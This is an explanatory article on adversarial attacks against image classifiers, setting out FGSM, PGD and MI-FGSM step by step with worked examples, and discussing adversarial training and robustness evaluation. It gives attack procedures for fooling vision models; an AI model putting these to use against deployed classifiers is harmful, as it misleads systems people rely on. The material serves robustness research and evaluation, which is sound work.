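# PGD and MI-FGSM attacks on image classifiers, and why adversarial training protects mainly against the attack used in training

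## Image classifiers, small perturbations and the parts of an attack

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides in *Adversarial Robustness* include a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After a faint, carefully computed pattern is added, the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

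Researchers have devised many procedures for finding such changes. Two well-known procedures, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), follow a classifier's gradients through a series of small steps. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples generated as it learns. The resulting classifier usually resists the attack used in training, but its resistance to other attacks varies widely, depending on how they differ from the training attack. The same terms are also used for newer systems. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) uses PGD against two models that answer questions about pictures.

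### Logits, loss and gradients

An image classifier computes one number, a logit, for each possible label from an image's pixel values. It predicts the label with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

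The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label. In this example, the loss is 0.13 if the picture shows a cat and 2.13 if it shows a dog.

To train a classifier, engineers compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and change the weights slightly to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights fixed and changes the image. The attacker computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and then changes the pixels to raise the loss. A higher loss makes a wrong label more likely, though it does not guarantee one, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

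### Perturbation sets, norms and budgets

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could simply paint an aeroplane over the pig. The perturbation set is the set of all changes that an attacker may make. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, δ for the change (one number per pixel value) and S for the perturbation set. Most research limits the size of δ by one of three norms:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
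- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squares.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

In an image of three pixels, the change (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of about 0.17 and an ℓ1 norm of 0.3. The change (0.3, 0, 0), which alters only one pixel, has a norm of 0.3 in all three cases. The two changes are therefore the same size under an ℓ1 limit, but an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows only the first, which is spread over all the pixels.

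The limit on the perturbation's size is called the budget, ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel value may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others, so the perturbation set is a box around the image. The attacker must also keep pixel values within the valid range, in practice by clipping any that fall outside it.

Papers give ε on two scales. Some use the steps from 0 to 255 in which digital images usually store brightness, and others divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses both scales, with ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The MNIST budget is about 77 brightness steps. Such a large budget makes sense only because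 the digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them after the change. A budget above 0.5 would be meaningless, because the attacker could then turn any image uniformly grey.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, small enough that the true label should stay the same. Each budget allows some perturbations that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.7, well over the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by more than 120 brightness steps, while the ℓ∞ budget allows only 8.

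Some perturbation sets are not defined by norms. The course notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) list small rotations and shifts of the image, which can change many pixel values greatly while the picture looks much the same.

### White-box attacks, transfer attacks and robust accuracy

A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model it targets, so the attacker needs full access to that model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on one model, the source, and tries it on another, the target. This can work because different networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that success depends heavily on how similar the two models are. A model that withstands transferred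 images may therefore still be easy to fool directly. Real attackers rarely have white-box access. Evaluators still prefer the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that for norm-limited changes the problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Every image that the attack causes the model to misclassify is vulnerable, but some of the counted images may be vulnerable too, because the attack can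 miss a harmful change. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Testing with a weak attack can greatly overstate a model's robustness. Uesato and colleagues re-tested PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 was 75% under the original style of evaluation, but fell below 10% under a search that doesn't need exact gradients. One common cause of such errors is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop pointing to harmful changes although such changes still exist. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds on robustness, but these are often far below the true value.

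Studies of attacks usually report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies. If the attacker tries every test image, this rate and the robust accuracy add up to 100%. Neither figure means much without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing success rates across threat models, because a model with a 60% attack success rate at a budget of 4/255 would be very different from one with the same rate at 16/255.

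### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest way to search the ℓ∞ box, and both PGD and MI-FGSM build on it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived it from the case of a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

Suppose that the loss is linear in the pixels. A change δ then adds g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ to the loss, where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i. Inside the box, each δᵢ may take any value from −ε to +ε, whatever happens to the other pixels, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. If it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The best change overall is therefore

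δ = ε · sign(g),

and the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Only the signs matter for the choice. A pixel with a tiny influence moves as far as one with a large influence, because in an ℓ∞ box moving it takes nothing away from the rest. Under an ℓ2 limit the pixels share one budget, and the best change follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, as the lecture slides of Chan (2020) show.

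A three-pixel example shows how the changes add up. Suppose that a classifier has two labels and that the logit of the correct label exceeds the other by

lead = 2.4 − 2x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃.

For the grey image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the lead is 0.4 and the prediction is correct. If the loss is minus the lead, its gradient is (2, −1, 3). With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the image to (0.6, 0.4, 0.6). The lead falls by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6, to −0.2, and the classifier misclassifies the image. Changing a single pixel by 0.1 would not have been enough, because even x₃, the most influential pixel, lowers the lead only to 0.1.

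In general, with n pixel values and an average gradient size of m, the loss rises by εmn. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. If the three-pixel classifier had 3,072 inputs instead, with the same average slope of 2 (chosen only for illustration), an ε of 0.00007, less than a fiftieth of one brightness step, would erase a lead of 0.4. Random noise of the same size has little effect on average, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

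The loss of a real network is not linear, but FGSM proceeds as if it were. The attacker computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes a single step of size ε:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and ∇ₓ for the gradient with respect to the pixels. For logistic regression, in which the loss depends on a single linear score, no other perturbation in the box raises the loss more than the FGSM step does (ignoring the limits on valid pixel values). Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

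For deep networks, FGSM is a guess based on the slope of the loss at one point. Goodfellow and colleagues took its success on these networks as evidence that they behave largely linearly. Later measurements count against that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output changes along straight lines through an image and found more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions. FGSM can still fool a network, but the slope at the start of the step may be a poor guide to the loss at its end. Attacks that take several smaller steps, such as PGD, recompute the slope at each step.

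### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unchanged images. Adversarial training replaces each image by its worst version within the perturbation set, and Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack: with the weights θ held fixed, find the allowed change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimisation is the training: adjust the weights so that this largest loss becomes small. In practice the two alternate. The training program draws a batch of images, searches for a harmful change to each under the current weights, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, supports this shortcut, since under its conditions the gradient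 at the worst image is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Deep networks do not strictly meet those conditions, and the search finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training all the same.

If training could drive the true inner maximum close to zero for an image, no change in S would fool the model on that image, whatever method the attacker used. This guarantee is lost when training replaces the maximum with an actual attack, because training then lowers the loss on the images that the attack finds. That loss can be low because few harmful changes remain, or because the remaining ones are hard for that attack to find. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the worst-case loss and the loss that the attack achieves.

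### Four parts of an attack

The inner problem leaves an attacker four things to choose:

- The perturbation set fixes which changes count as allowed, for example an ℓ∞ box with ε = 8/255.
- The loss is the quantity that the attacker tries to raise. Cross-entropy is the usual choice. A margin loss, such as minus the lead in the three-pixel example, works on the logits directly, and Uesato and colleagues prefer it because logits respond to the pixels in a more linear way than probabilities do.
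- The search method is the procedure that looks for a high-loss image inside the set. FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM (which lets earlier gradients influence each new step) are all search methods.
- The source of the gradients may be the target itself or another model. An attacker can also estimate gradients from the target's outputs, or do without them.

AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, varies several of these while keeping the perturbation set fixed. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on only the images that the classifier has labeled correctly so far. Two use the same variant of PGD with different losses. Another searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the last, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

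A model is specialised when it is more accurate under its training attack than under other attacks. It can be specialised to any of the four parts of an attack. A model that withstands FGSM but fails against PGD, with the same box, loss and source of gradients, is specialised to the search method. One that withstands attacks computed from its own gradients but fails on images transferred from another network is specialised to the source. A model specialised to the loss may withstand cross-entropy attacks but fail under a margin loss, and one specialised to the box may withstand changes inside the ℓ∞ box but fail when someone rotates the picture. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change one part and keep the other three. Testing a model trained on its own PGD images with MI-FGSM images from a different network changes both the search method and the source, so the experimenter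 cannot tell which of them caused a drop in accuracy.

A claim of white-box robustness within a given box covers every loss, search method and source of gradients, so a failure on any of these refutes the claim. A failure outside the box does not refute it, though it may matter just as much to a user. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives an extreme two-class example in which a model is perfectly robust within the budget but has the highest possible risk over a larger set of changes.

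Robust overfitting, which differs from being specialised to the training attack, occurs when robust accuracy on test images falls during training while robust accuracy on the training images still rises. The attack stays the same, but the model fails on new images. Mądry and Kolter's slides show a related effect, a gap between training and test accuracy that is small after ordinary training and large after adversarial training. A model can have a wide gap without being specialised if its test accuracy is equally low under every attack. If a model handles new images as well as old ones under the training attack but fails on both under another, it is specialised despite having no gap.

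## How projected gradient descent searches for an adversarial image

PGD replaces FGSM's single step of size ε with a series of smaller ones, each based on a new gradient. If a step takes the image outside the perturbation set, the attacker moves it back in, which is the "projection" in the name.

### The algorithm line by line

The attacker has an image x, its correct label y and a classifier whose weights θ stay fixed, and chooses a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of restarts. For the ℓ∞ box, the procedure is:

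1. Random start: for each pixel value, draw a number uniformly between −ε and ε. These numbers form the first change, δ₀.
2. Gradient: run the classifier on x + δₜ, compute the loss for the correct label, and work backwards through the network to get the gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Sign step: add α to every pixel value with a positive gradient and subtract α from every pixel value with a negative one.
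4. Projection: clip each pixel's total change to between −ε and ε, then clip the pixel itself to the valid range.
5. Repetition: go back to line 2 until T steps are complete.
6. Restart: go back to line 1 and draw a new random start. The attack succeeds if any of the runs produces an image that the classifier mislabels.

Leaving aside the clipping to the valid range, lines 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

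δₜ₊₁ = clip_[−ε, ε] ( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y)) ).

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) defines projection onto a set as moving to the nearest point of that set in Euclidean distance. This is easy for a box, because each pixel value has its own interval. With ε = 8, a pixel of brightness 100 can range from 92 to 108, and a pixel of brightness 250 can range from 242 to 255, the top of the valid range. If a step moves the second pixel to 257, the projection sets it to 255. Without projection, 20 steps of size 2 could move a pixel by 40.

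Line 2 takes nearly all the computing time and also separates PGD from FGSM. How much the repeated gradients matter depends on how fast the gradient turns as the image changes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) measured this on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. It used the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Early in the attack, the similarity averaged 0.76 for a network adversarially trained with ε = 0.1, but only 0.20 for one trained with ε = 0.2. In the second network, the gradient at one point poorly predicted the gradient one step later. The results cover one small architecture and one dataset, so the exact values may not carry over to larger models.

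### Ascent under the name of descent

The name comes from optimisation, where gradient descent is the standard method for making a function smaller. An attacker wants to raise the loss L, which is the same as lowering −L, so Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss. Descent subtracts the gradient of −L, so the two minus signs cancel and the formula has a plus sign in front of α.

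In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label, y′, and the method really does descend. The attacker computes the loss as if y′ were correct and makes it smaller:

δₜ₊₁ = clip_[−ε, ε] ( δₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y′)) ).

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used this form with the label that the classifier considered least likely for the original image. They chose that label because many of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, are very similar. An untargeted attack on ImageNet often makes the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another, while the least likely label is usually something very different, such as an aeroplane.

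### The difference from I-FGSM

The same paper by Kurakin and colleagues introduced the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which they called the basic iterative method. It uses the same sign steps and clipping as PGD, but starts from the original image rather than a random point in the box. The gradients determine every step after that, so restarting I-FGSM on the same image only repeats the same result. PGD's restarts can end at different images because each begins at a new random point.

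Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with the iterative methods by attacking Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at a budget of 2 brightness steps, and larger budgets up to 32 hardly lowered it further. I-FGSM caused more errors than FGSM at budgets below 48 and made finer changes. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full ε, so at large budgets the noise makes the picture unrecognizable even to people. An iterative attack can reverse a pixel's direction when the gradient changes sign, and can leave the pixel short of its limit.

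Researchers don't always distinguish PGD from the basic iterative method. Maini and colleagues say that the literature typically calls the basic iterative method an ℓ∞ PGD attack, and some recent studies of "PGD" start every run at the original image. A reader comparing two PGD results therefore has to check where the runs started.

### The ℓ2 version

Under an ℓ2 limit, the perturbation set is a ball rather than a box, and both the step and the projection change. Write g for the gradient at x + δₜ. The step follows g itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it has become too long:

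u = δₜ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

δₜ₊₁ = ε · u / max(ε, ‖u‖₂).

For a two-pixel image with gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, an ℓ2 step of size 0.1 is (0.06, 0.08). The ℓ∞ step would be (0.1, 0.1). If the total ℓ2 change reached (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and ε were 0.5, the projection would halve it to (0.3, 0.4). The projection shortens the change without altering its direction, whereas clipping to a box can alter the direction.

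Both steps follow FGSM's rule of making the change that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear. Under the ℓ1 norm, this rule changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, which makes the search slow, so Maini and colleagues change between 5 and 20 pixel values at a time.

Dividing by the length of the gradient has a practical purpose too. Near the original image the gradient is often tiny, so a step proportional to it would hardly move. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the logit of the correct label is p − 1, where p is the probability of that label. If the classifier is 99.99% sure of the correct answer, this derivative is only −0.0001. The ℓ2 step discards the gradient's length and the sign step discards every pixel's gradient size, so a confident classifier can't slow either attack down in this way. (If the gradient is so small that the computer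 rounds it to zero, both steps fail.)

### A one-pixel example

Suppose the attacker may change only one pixel value, by an amount v between −8 and 8, and the loss is 0 at the original image, where v = 0. As v increases from −8, the loss rises with slope 1 to a local maximum of 3 at v = 3, falls with slope −1 to 1 at v = 5, and then rises with slope 2 to its overall maximum of 7 at v = 8, the edge of the allowed range.

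With α = 2 and four steps from the original image, the search goes as follows:

| Step | v before | Slope there | v after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The search jumps back and forth between v = 2 and v = 4, on either side of the low peak, and ends at a loss of 2. More steps would not help, because the slope at each point sends the search back to the other. If the classifier mislabels the image only when the loss exceeds 5, every v above 7 gives an adversarial example, but an evaluator who relied on this run would count the image as robust.

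A random start can make the attack succeed. For example, at v = 6.5 the slope is 2, the step leads to 8.5, and the projection moves v back to 8, where the loss is 7. Every start above 5 ends at 8, while starts below 5 either get stuck around the low peak or run out of steps before reaching 8. The successful starts occupy 3 of the 16 units of the range, so a single random start fails with probability 13/16. Twenty independent starts all fail with probability (13/16)²⁰, or about 1.6%. Running all twenty takes 80 gradient computations.

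The step size also affects the outcome. With α = 0.4, the search from the original image climbs closer to the low peak and then alternates between v = 2.8 and v = 3.2, where the loss is 2.8. With α = 6, it jumps over the dip to v = 6 and reaches the maximum on the next step. FGSM reaches it in its single step of 8. More steps and smaller steps do not always find a higher loss, although they usually do on real networks. Large steps, however, can jump over a narrow peak.

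Real images have thousands of pixel values, which can make a good start much rarer. If the attacker needed to start above 5 in each of ten pixels, only (3/16)¹⁰ of starts would work, or about 1 in 19 million. Whether twenty restarts are enough therefore depends on the loss surfaces of real networks.

### The loss surface of real networks

Mądry and colleagues explored the loss surface by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ box around each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. They continued every run until the loss levelled off, and tested both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

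For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The adversarially trained networks had much lower final losses than the ordinary ones. In separate plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose similarly from every start and levelled off after a small number of steps.

The runs appear to have climbed different peaks. Their endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along the straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The box thus contained many separate maxima of similar height, unlike the one-pixel example, which had one peak of 3 and another of 7.

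Some of the harmful changes had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. To a first approximation, a small step in such a direction lowers the loss, and the loss rises only further out. FGSM can never produce such a change, because it moves every pixel in the direction of that gradient's sign. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss along the FGSM and PGD directions for five CIFAR-10 images. FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster near the original image, but PGD had always reached a higher loss by the edge of the box.

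Based on these results, Mądry and colleagues treated PGD as a stand-in for all attacks that use gradients, though they acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. Their experiment shows that PGD rarely, if ever, reaches such maxima, but it doesn't show how many there are. If 1 start in 100,000 led to a higher maximum, 100,000 starts would still have about a 37% chance of missing it. If 1 start in 1,000 led there, they would almost certainly find it. The sample of images was also small, so it could easily have left out an image with an unusual surface.

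### Step size, steps and restarts

Each PGD step requires a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) explains that T steps therefore require T passes of each kind. Running the attack from R starting points multiplies both counts by R. FGSM requires only one pass of each kind. The step size α doesn't change the amount of computation per step, but a smaller α requires more steps to cover the same distance.

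A pixel can travel at most αT, the step size times the number of steps. A run from the original image needs at least ε to reach the edge of the box. From a random start, a pixel may begin at one edge and need 2ε to reach the other. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one brightness level and, to limit computation, took only slightly more than they needed to reach the edge. Later attacks mostly allow more movement. Durgule used 20 steps of ε/4, and the average loss levelled off before the last step. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, also used steps of ε/4 but allowed up to 1,000 of them, following published recommendations for evaluating defences.

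| Attack | ε | α | Steps | αT as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, I-FGSM | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 testing | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training, ℓ∞ | 0.03 | 0.003 | 40 | 4 |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | 5 |
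| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.025 | 20 | 5 |
| Doldo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | up to 1,000 | 250 |

No step size is best for every model. Doldo and colleagues chose ε/4 because it gave fairly good results, but they note that it wasn't optimal for all the models they tested. APGD, a later variant of PGD, adjusts the step size automatically during the run.

Mądry and colleagues' tests of their adversarially trained MNIST network give an idea of what extra computation buys. All these attacks are white-box attacks with ε = 0.3:

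| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Going from 40 gradients to 2,000 lowers the measured accuracy by about four percentage points. This matters to an evaluator because the 40-gradient attack missed a harmful change to each of the additional misclassified images. It also qualifies the finding that all maxima have similar losses. When an image is close to the boundary between two labels, a small difference in loss can decide whether the classifier gets it wrong, so restarts can still matter. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' larger adversarially trained network from 50.0% to 45.8%, and other settings did not lower it much further.

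The trade-off is different in adversarial training because the attack has to run again for every batch of images. With 7 steps, the program makes seven forward and backward passes per batch to find the changes and one more to update the weights, about eight times the computation of ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used no restarts in training, but the starts still varied because the program drew a new random one each time an image came up again.

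### Runs that go in circles

In the one-pixel example, the search returned to v = 2 on the third step. Each step depends only on the current position, so from then on the search could only repeat itself. Doldo and colleagues observed that searches on full-size images that withstand the attack often repeat in the same way, and used this to save computation.

With a fixed step size, each pixel's change can take only a few values. If a run starts at zero with α = ε/4, and the valid pixel range doesn't interfere, every change is one of the nine multiples of ε/4 from −ε to ε. A whole image still has far too many possible combinations for this limit alone to bring a run back to an earlier image in a reasonable time. The edge of the box makes a return much more likely because it holds many of the pixels in place.

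In a two-pixel example, the changes v₁ and v₂ must stay between −8 and 8. The loss is highest at (12, 1), outside this box, and falls off evenly with distance from that point. With α = 2, a run from (0, 0) goes to (2, 2), (4, 0), (6, 2), (8, 0), (8, 2) and back to (8, 0). Once v₁ reaches 8, each gradient step moves it outside the box and the projection returns it to 8, while v₂ alternates between 0 and 2, on either side of its best value, 1. Doldo and colleagues found cycles of this type on the boundary of the box, some of them longer than two steps, but saw none in the interior. Interior cycles like the one in the one-pixel example are possible in theory but apparently rare in images with many pixels.

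Their modified attack stores a short numerical fingerprint of every change it has tried. It stops as soon as the classifier mislabels the image, which counts as a success, or as soon as a fingerprint recurs, which counts as a failure. Stopping at a repeat loses nothing. The classifier has already labelled every image in the cycle correctly, and all further steps would lead to those same images. (This assumes that the classifier gives the same output each time for the same image.)

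Doldo and colleagues compared standard PGD with the modified attack on twelve defended models from RobustBench, allowing up to 1,000 steps per image and starting every run from the original image. On each model, robust accuracy was the same under both attacks. The modified attack needed between 42% and 96% fewer steps on ten of the models. On ConvNeXt-L, a large ImageNet model, the total fell from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million. On the other two models, both trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), it saved less than 2% of the steps, because runs on images that withstood the attack usually reached the 1,000-step limit without repeating. The extra bookkeeping made the attack slightly slower on those two.

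Nearly all the savings come from images on which the attack never succeeds. When the attack did succeed, it typically took two or three steps. According to Doldo and colleagues, three common software libraries for PGD run every step without checking whether the attack has already succeeded. Adding that check is worthwhile even for models that rarely produce cycles. But the attack needs hundreds or thousands of steps to succeed on a few images, so lowering the step limit for every image would overstate robustness.

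An attacker can also use the saved steps for new random starts. Doldo and colleagues tried this on the seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, with a total of 500 steps per image and a new start after each cycle. No model's robust accuracy changed by more than 0.34 percentage points, which agrees with the earlier finding that different starts tend to reach similar losses.

Early stopping works only because PGD computes each step from the gradient at the current image, without using earlier gradients. In an attack with momentum, the next step also depends on previous gradients, so the search can return to the same image and then move in a different direction.

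## How MI-FGSM adds momentum to the search

At each step of MI-FGSM, the attacker adds the new gradient to a running sum of earlier ones and moves the image in the direction of that sum. This use of momentum comes from optimisation, where it helps a search pass over small bumps, much as a heavy ball keeps rolling. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) traces MI-FGSM to the "heavy-ball" method of the mathematician Boris Polyak.

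*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced MI-FGSM mainly to improve transfer attacks. I-FGSM fools an undefended classifier on almost every image when the attacker has that classifier's gradients, but the resulting images often fail against other classifiers. Dong and colleagues won both the untargeted and targeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference using MI-FGSM on several models at once.

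### The update rule

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ, which sets how much the earlier gradients count. For the ℓ∞ box, the procedure is:

1. Set the step size α to ε/T. Start from the original image, x₀ = x, with a running sum g₀ of zero for every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ.
3. Divide this gradient by its ℓ1 norm and add the result to μ times the running sum:

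   gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁.

4. Move every pixel by α in the direction given by the sign of the new sum:

   xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

5. Go back to line 2 until T steps are complete.

MI-FGSM needs no projection onto the ε-box, because T steps of size ε/T cannot move a pixel by more than ε. The attacker must still keep brightness within the valid range. With ε = 16 and T = 10, each step moves a pixel by 1.6 brightness levels, so ten steps move it by at most 16. A pixel reaches the edge of the box only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. If one of the ten steps goes the other way, the pixel ends 12.8 levels from its original value.

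The division in line 3 scales every gradient to the same total size before adding it to the sum. Dong and colleagues included it because the size of the gradient varied a lot from step to step. Suppose an image has two pixels. The first gradient is (0.003, −0.001), which is tiny because the classifier is still confident, and the second is (−1, 3). Dividing them by their ℓ1 norms gives (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75). With μ = 1 the sum is (0.5, 0.5), so both pixels become brighter. Without the division the sum would be (−0.997, 2.999), which has the same signs as the second gradient alone, so the first gradient would have no effect on this step. Dong and colleagues note that any other norm would work as well as ℓ1.

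With μ = 0, the sum contains only the current gradient, so MI-FGSM is the same as I-FGSM. With μ = 1, it is the unweighted total of all normalised gradients so far. Between 0 and 1, older gradients count less than newer ones. For example, with μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps ago counts one eighth as much as the current one. Above 1, older gradients count more. With μ = 2 and ten steps, the first three gradients carry almost 90% of the total weight in the last step, so the attack behaves much like a single FGSM step.

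Comparing MI-FGSM with I-FGSM at the same α and T isolates the effect of momentum, which is MI-FGSM's memory of past gradients. A comparison with PGD would also reflect the two attacks' different step sizes and PGD's random start.

For an ℓ2 limit, Dong and colleagues replace the sign step with a step of length α along the sum itself:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂.

Again α = ε/T, and the total change cannot be longer than ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker adds up the normalised gradients of the loss for the wanted label y′ and, as in targeted PGD, subtracts the step:

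xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

### Crossing a dip in the loss

In the earlier one-pixel example, the loss had a low peak of 3 at v = 3, a dip at v = 5 and its maximum of 7 at v = 8, the edge of the allowed range. I-FGSM with four steps of size 2 moved back and forth between v = 2 and v = 4. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 and the same steps crosses the dip. With a single pixel, dividing the gradient by its ℓ1 norm leaves only its sign, so each step adds 1 or −1 to the running sum.

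| Step | v before | Slope there | Running sum | v after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

At v = 4 the slope is negative, but the two earlier positive gradients outweigh it. The sum at step 3 is μ² + μ − 1, which is positive only if μ is above about 0.62. With μ = 0.5, the search turns back at v = 4 and finishes with a loss of 2, as I-FGSM does.

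FGSM also reaches v = 8 here, so momentum has no advantage over a single large step on this loss. Suppose instead that the high peak lies inside the range. After the dip, the loss climbs from 1 to 7 at v = 5.75 and then falls with slope −2 to 2.5 at v = 8. FGSM steps past the peak to v = 8, where the loss is 2.5. MI-FGSM arrives at v = 6 as before, but the slope there is now negative. The running sum drops to 0, so the pixel stays at v = 6, where the loss is 6.5.

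Momentum can also weaken the attack. If the loss peaks only at v = 3 and falls beyond it with slope −0.5, MI-FGSM moves past the peak to v = 6, while I-FGSM stays near it.

| Shape of the loss | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low peak at 3, high peak at the edge | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Low peak at 3, high peak at 5.75 | 2.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Single peak at 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

On undefended ImageNet classifiers, I-FGSM already fools the attacked model nearly every time, so momentum can barely raise the white-box success rate. It does make the same adversarial images more likely to fool other models.

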